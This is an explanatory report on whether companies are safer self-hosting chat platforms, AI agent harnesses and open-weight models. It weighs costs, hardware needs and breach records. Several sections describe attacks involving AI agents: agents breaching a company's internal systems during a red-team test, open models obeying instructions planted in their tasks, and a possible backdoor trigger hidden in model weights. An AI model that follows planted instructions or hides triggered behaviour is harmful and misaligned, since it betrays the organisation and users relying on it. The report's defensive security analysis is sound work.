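Buzz lets whoever runs each agent choose its model. If Ben's agent uses Claude and Chen's uses a GPT model, text from one channel goes to two vendors. Mattermost gives a company more control because its administrators decide which model services an agent can use. But if they set a vendor's model as the backup for a local one, text will leave the company whenever the local model fails, and people in the channel may not notice.

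A self-managed code host can also send text to outside servers. GitLab, for example, offers self-hosting customers models that it manages. If an administrator picks one of these models for a feature, all of that feature's requests go through GitLab's servers, according to GitLab's *Models and hardware requirements*.

Some companies use a model inside their own cloud account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which Mattermost includes among its "sovereign" options. The company controls the network and who can log in, but the text still goes to machines that the cloud provider operates.

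A Buzz agent can avoid vendors altogether by running its model requests on another member's computer. The text travels there encrypted, without passing through the Buzz server. That computer has to decrypt the text to run the model, so Alice would need to trust the colleague who owns it.

### Working without an internet connection

Disconnecting the system from the internet takes much more preparation than hosting it. GitLab requires customers to obtain an exemption from its usual online licensing before they buy. They then use a connected computer to download the program that links GitLab to the model, the software that runs the model, the environment in which agents work and the model itself. In GitLab's example, the downloads total nearly 60 GB, including 48 GB for the model. The customer moves them into the closed network on a drive or through an approved transfer system.

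Some of the software is still designed to use an internet connection. Unless an administrator changes two settings, GitLab's gateway tries to contact the company's customer portal, and each request can take 20 seconds longer. Upgrading GitLab also requires bringing in a matching set of programs, though the model can stay the same.

GitLab's example uses Mistral Small 24B, which supports code suggestions and chat, but in its list of supported models, GitLab rates it as unsuitable for the Duo Agent Platform. A company that copied the example exactly would probably find the model useful for chat but disappointing as an agent.

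Mattermost says most disconnected organisations update their models monthly or quarterly. It recommends testing each new version on familiar tasks and keeping the old one ready in case the new one does worse. A disconnected billing agent could prepare 300 corrected invoices but, unlike the original, couldn't email them. Somebody would have to move them to a connected machine first.

### What a company of twenty would need

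Suppose the company has twenty employees, and ten agent requests reach the model at once on a busy afternoon. The chat server is the easy part to host, and Block's *Run your own Buzz relay* uses the same set-up for it on a laptop and on a rented server.

The model needs far more. GitLab rates Devstral 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters, as fully capable of running its agents. Mistral Small's 24 billion parameters take up 48 GB, or two bytes each, so at the same precision Devstral 2 needs

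123 billion × 2 bytes = 246 GB

before it has read any text. The larger version of Nvidia's A100, the graphics card in GitLab's examples, has 80 GB of memory. Four of them would hold the model and leave 74 GB for the ten conversations. GitLab is more cautious with Mixtral 8x22B, an older model of similar size, and sets a minimum of eight such cards. The machine around them needs at least 8 processor cores and 32 GB of ordinary memory, and GitLab recommends 64 GB for most models.

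GitLab also measured Mixtral's speed on eight cards. With ten requests at once, each took 20.6 seconds on average and produced about 630 tokens, or roughly 470 words. An agent may call the model many times during one task, and thirty calls in a row at that speed would take about ten minutes, plus the time its tools need. Newer cards should be faster, but Devstral 2 does more computation per word than Mixtral, so the company should test its own combination of cards and model before buying.

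A smaller model would cost less to run. Qwen3.6-35B needs about 70 GB by the same calculation, so two cards would hold it comfortably. GitLab lists it as compatible with its agents, but that support is in beta, and GitLab doesn't help with problems specific to the model. Renting a model requires none of these cards, which gives the company a strong incentive to keep sending text to a vendor.

Somebody also has to maintain the system. For Buzz, that means backing up the database, the object store, the Git files, the server's private key and the owner's key. If the server's key is replaced, other programs may reject the new one. Changing the server's web address creates a new, empty community. With a local model, the same person also has to take care of the graphics cards and test new versions.

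Block, GitLab and Mattermost don't give a staffing figure in their setup guides. For a company of twenty, a reasonable guess is one engineer part-time, plus a second person who can restore the server when the first is on holiday. A disconnected system would take more of their time, because someone has to carry in every update by hand.

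## Does self-hosting open-source agents make an organisation safer?

Whether self-hosting makes an organisation safer depends largely on how attackers get in and who maintains the server. A company that self-hosts pays for graphics cards and part of an engineer's time. In return, sellers of self-hosted software mostly promise control, which buyers may take to mean safety.

### The case for owning the servers

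Block complains that companies are building their agents inside proprietary platforms, each with its own rules about what agents may access and which models they may use. It wants companies to "own their AI workspace the way they own their code". *Jack Dorsey's Block takes on Slack with Buzz* (Constantin, 2026) describes the pitch similarly. Mattermost aims at customers with more to protect, such as government security teams and electricity grid operators. If these customers also run the model themselves, their staff can create and manage agents entirely on site.

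Some public bodies also have a political reason. Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body. American sanctions on court officials had raised fears that a US supplier might have to cut the court off.

Put together, the argument that self-hosting makes an organisation safer has six claims:

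1. Vendors that hold a company's messages and credentials expose it to theft.
2. A company that runs its own servers removes that exposure.
3. Anyone can inspect open-source code, so its flaws come to light.
4. The company can run the software at least as securely as a vendor would.
5. Open-weight models are good enough to replace rented ones.
6. Independence protects the company from a vendor's new terms or a government's order.

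The claim about models matters only if the company also wants to keep the text its agent reads. Independence could be valuable even if self-hosting did nothing to prevent theft.

### What intruders reached through vendors

In August 2025, thieves used a sales chatbot's credentials to reach the data of hundreds of companies. The chatbot, Drift, talks to visitors on corporate websites and sends sales leads to each company's Salesforce database, so it holds OAuth tokens for those companies' accounts. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to the development platform of Salesloft, which makes Drift, between March and June, and stole the tokens.

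The stolen tokens were valid, so the thieves didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they had also taken tokens for Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, and that they searched the stolen data for more keys. A Google analyst knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention stolen tokens. Google warned of the theft six days later.

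Anthropic had a more limited intrusion in October 2026, when Cathedral, a security start-up, ran AI agents against the company under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's account that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, staffing and IT systems, but said the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

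Cathedral's agents reached some business contact details and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before turning to another supplier's business software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing.

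These incidents show that the exposure is real and extends to a vendor's suppliers. A company can vet its chat vendor carefully and still know nothing about the sales software that vendor uses.

### What moving the servers would have changed

If the billing company had run its own chat server in 2025 but connected Drift to its customer records at Salesforce, the thieves could still have taken the records. They couldn't have used a Slack token against the company, because it would have had no Slack account. But if the company had also connected Drift to its own chat server, and that server accepted connections from the internet, a stolen token could have worked there too.

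Self-hosting the agent's harness lets a company store some credentials itself instead of leaving them with a vendor. Claude Tag keeps the key to the company's data warehouse in a store that Anthropic runs, whereas a self-hosted harness can keep it in the company's own store. A theft from Anthropic's store would then not expose that key, but the company would have to protect its own store.

A little arithmetic shows when the move pays off. Let *t* be the chance that an intruder gets in through a connected tool in a given year. Let *v* be the chance of a break-in through the chat and agent software if a vendor hosts it, and *s* the chance if the company does. If these routes are independent, the chance of a break-in by at least one of them is

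1 − (1 − v)(1 − t) with the vendor, and

1 − (1 − s)(1 − t) on the company's own servers.

Self-hosting therefore lowers the risk by (v − s)(1 − t), which is negative if the company is a worse host than the vendor.

Real values for these chances are hard to establish, so the figures here are invented. If *t* is 5% and *v* is 1%, the yearly risk is 5.95%. Halving the risk from hosting, to 0.5%, only lowers the total to about 5.5%, while tripling it, to 3%, raises the total to about 7.9%. A company whose main risk comes from connected tools may gain more by disconnecting a few of them than by moving its chat.

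### Who inspects open code

OpenClaw, the open-source harness used in *Agents of Chaos*, has received plenty of scrutiny. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 arrived in the second half of February, while maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch.

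So outsiders examine popular open code, and in this case they found many flaws. The same mistake recurred in the code for connecting to 15 messaging services, which identified trusted senders by details that people could change. A careful engineer could have spotted this, but most people install an agent to save themselves work, not to review its code. They rely on strangers to inspect it and then have to install the fixes.

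With closed software, outsiders often have to infer the rules from how a product behaves, as Michael and Roesner did with the five agents they studied. Closed products may also contain the same mistakes as open ones. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that companies often base proprietary agents on open-source ones or copy them directly. A flaw that the open project has fixed could survive in a closed copy, where few people can look for it.

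Attackers can also compromise open-source software through the packages and add-ons it depends on. In 2026, a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI models. According to the newsletter Savvymonk, that code led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI companies. Thieves took an estimated 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, Slack messages and passport scans. Fortune (2026) linked data from Mercor to outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

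OpenClaw users had a similar problem with downloaded skills. According to Tenable, the security company Koi found a few hundred malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public library. An administrator who had read all of OpenClaw's own code could still have installed one of them.

A company that self-hosts can wait a week before installing any new version, so that other people have time to notice malicious code. But waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for another week, and last spring OpenClaw could have had dozens of them. A vendor faces the same choice, though it can spread the cost of checking updates over many customers.

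An open-weight model can't be inspected in the same way as open code. Its parameters are billions of numbers, and Chen can't tell from reading them whether the maker trained the model to behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase.

### Whether a company can run the server as well as a vendor

OpenClaw is designed to run on one person's device, out of reach of strangers. According to *ASTELD* (2026), many people have instead put it on the open internet, some by misconfiguring it, some by running it on a rented cloud machine, and some deliberately. Several groups have scanned the internet to count these exposed agents, and their counts differ widely.

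Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported 40,214 exposed instances. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) put the figure at more than 135,000 on 12 February, and *ASTELD* cites about 500,000 in late March. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reports that a scan by the security company Censys found over 54,000 exposed control panels. The scans probably counted different things, so they don't show whether exposure grew or shrank.

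The share of installations that an attacker could easily take over is just as uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's source called 63% of those it observed vulnerable. *ASTELD* cites more than 15,000 that attackers could exploit directly, around 3% of its much larger total. Some owners had set no password, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes over 900 such installations leaking keys, access tokens and conversation histories.

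Many of these agents probably belong to hobbyists, so the figures for n8n are more relevant to a company. n8n is an automation platform that connects services such as Slack and Google Drive to AI models, and it stores the credentials for them. In July 2026, Censys (2026) found 113,926 n8n servers reachable from the internet. It could read the version number on 89% of them, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw, as Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports. That comes to

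113,926 × 0.89 × 0.76 ≈ 77,000

servers with a known critical flaw and, quite possibly, keys to other systems.

Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed servers, notes that exposure doesn't prove a break-in. Its scan shows that exposing agent servers to the internet is a common mistake, but it can't show what proportion of companies make it because it misses servers inside private networks.

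Attackers have also broken into self-hosted code servers. In December 2025, the security company Wiz reported signs of compromise on more than 700 of about 1,400 exposed servers running Gogs, a small open-source code host. The attackers used a flaw that had no fix yet, so prompt updating wouldn't have helped, but keeping the servers off the open internet would have.

Organisations that self-host have less and less time to install a security fix before attackers can exploit the hole. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*. Published fixes for a self-hosted open-source chat server give attackers the same kind of information. A vendor that runs its own servers can update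 them before it publishes anything. When Slack patched the hole that PromptArmor had found in Slack AI, customers didn't need to install a server update.

A small company can avoid much of this danger by putting its server on a private network that only employees' devices can join, where strangers scanning the internet won't find it. An attacker could still reach the server through an employee's infected laptop, and the company will have to give up some convenient links to outside services.

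### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one on 3 December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

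*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can train towards tests they have seen. A company's own work is more like a private test, so published scores may overstate how well the model it downloads will perform.

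The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would take up 5,600 GB and fill 70 of the 80 GB cards described earlier. Even at half a byte each, they would need 18 cards. The company of twenty would realistically run a much smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

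Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four months. At that rate, an agent that is L months behind could handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4), or about 1.7 for three months and 8 for a year. This is only a rough guide because the calculation mixes different tests, but it helps explain why a small local model may summarise a complaint well and then lose track during a long repair to the invoicing program.

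A model's resistance to hostile instructions matters at least as much for safety as its skill does. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents with malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Agents using DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading American models. The tested models are now old, and the result may not apply to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

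The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or risky biology tasks in one evaluation. That evaluation tested whether a model obeys a harmful user, not whether it obeys a stranger's text inside a document. Open-weight models don't always do worse. GLM-5.3 had the best balance of privacy and usefulness in Yang and colleagues' tests, though the smaller open-weight models Wei and colleagues tested often forgot cancellations.

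Downloading a model has one clear security advantage, because the company can test it and know that nobody will change it afterwards. But attackers can download the same model and try thousands of hostile messages on their own machines until one works, without any vendor noticing.

### New terms and government orders

In May 2025, Slack changed its terms to bar outside software from using its API to copy messages in bulk or keep a long-term index of them. Reuters reported that this affected Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a company's documents and messages. Slack could restrict how Glean's product used messages that Glean's own customers had written. A company that hosts its own chat server can let any search tool or agent index its messages.

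A government can disrupt a supplier too. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. A defence contractor that had built its work around Claude might have to replace it before the litigation was resolved.

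The judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That concern is weaker with a downloaded model, because its maker can't alter the copy an organisation runs itself. The maker could still have trained in unwanted behaviour before releasing it.

Companies that use open-weight models still face political risk. The strongest of these models are Chinese, and Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models. A government that objects to Claude could later object to a Chinese model too. A contractor's downloaded copy would still run, but the contractor might not be allowed to use it.

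Self-hosted software can also come with commercial conditions. A company using Mattermost needs a paid licence to restrict who may use an agent. Buzz's licence lets a company keep using and changing the code even if Block stops maintaining it, but the company would then have to find security flaws itself.

The strongest argument for self-hosting is about continuity more than theft, and it holds only if the company can afford to run what it owns. An organisation can get some of the same benefit without moving its systems. A change of terms would be only an inconvenience if Ben keeps exports of the company's data and tests a second model every few months.

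### Risks that hosting leaves unchanged

OpenClaw's users run the software themselves, so their complaints show which security problems remain with self-hosting. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and identified 521 weaknesses. Access problems, such as exposed controls and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, leaks of sensitive information 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. The study counted what people reported, so it doesn't measure how often each problem caused harm.

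An agent with too much access poses the same risk wherever it runs. Dana can read the agent's answer to Alice whether the server belongs to Slack or to the organisation. Self-hosting may even widen the agent's access by accident, because a harness on Ben's laptop can often open whatever Ben's account can.

A customer's complaint can also carry the same hidden instruction to a self-hosted agent. Self-hosting helps against this attack only if the company uses it to remove one of the three conditions for theft. A disconnected network, for instance, leaves the agent no direct way to send data to an outsider, but a self-hosted server with an ordinary internet connection lacks this protection.

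Self-hosting doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes, such as sending 300 wrong invoices. A weaker local model may make more mistakes, and the company will have fewer people watching for them than a large vendor does.

Running an open harness lets a company add its own defences. Chen could add rules against prompt injection like SEAgent's, or make the harness write the requester's name into every database query. With a closed product, he could only ask the vendor to add them. This advantage is worth little unless Chen has time to write and test the defences.

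### A start-up, a hospital and a defence contractor

The six claims hold to different degrees in different organisations. These are typical cases, and a particular start-up or hospital may be better or worse prepared.

| | Ten-person start-up | Hospital | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a theft at a vendor | Lost code and customer details | Exposed patient records | Exposed military information |
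| Who would look after the server | An engineer with another job | An IT department with many older systems | A security team |
| Model it could run | A small one | A small or medium one | A large one, if the customer allows it |
| Need for independence | Usually low | High for anything used in treatment | High |
| Sensible starting point | Rent | Host selected parts | Host restricted work |

The start-up would probably become less safe by hosting everything itself, because its founders can't watch a server at night as its vendors can. It would do better to rent the chat service and the model, give the agent few permissions and disconnect tools it no longer uses. If a customer's contract forbids sending its data to outside models, the start-up could run a small model on a private network for that customer's work and keep everything else with its vendors.

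The hospital has more reason to keep its data on its own servers, since a patient can't change a leaked diagnosis the way a company can change a stolen password. In the US, a vendor that handles patient records must sign a contract accepting legal duties to protect them, but the contract doesn't prevent theft. The hospital's own servers are vulnerable too. In 2024, ransomware disabled systems at Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system, and at the hospital chain Ascension, whose staff lost access to electronic records.

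A hospital could start with one narrow job, such as drafting discharge letters on a local model. An older model may be good enough for this, and a doctor can check each letter against the record. The hospital should host the model itself only if someone is on duty to fix the server and staff can write the letters themselves when it fails. Otherwise, a rented service with access to only a narrow set of records would be safer. An agent that also reads emails from the public should run separately, wherever the hospital hosts it.

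A defence contractor may have to start with the rules on where it can keep its data. If some work must stay on a disconnected network, the contractor can't use an ordinary rented agent for it. It can host its own agent or, for some government work, use a disconnected cloud region. The contractor is also likely to have the staff to run the system, and the lack of an internet connection protects the system against internet scans and the easiest ways of leaking data.

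The drawbacks for the contractor are a weaker model, particularly if its customer rules out Chinese ones, and slower updates. It also still has to limit what the agent can reach inside the network. Otherwise an insider, such as an engineer cleared for one project, could ask the agent about another.
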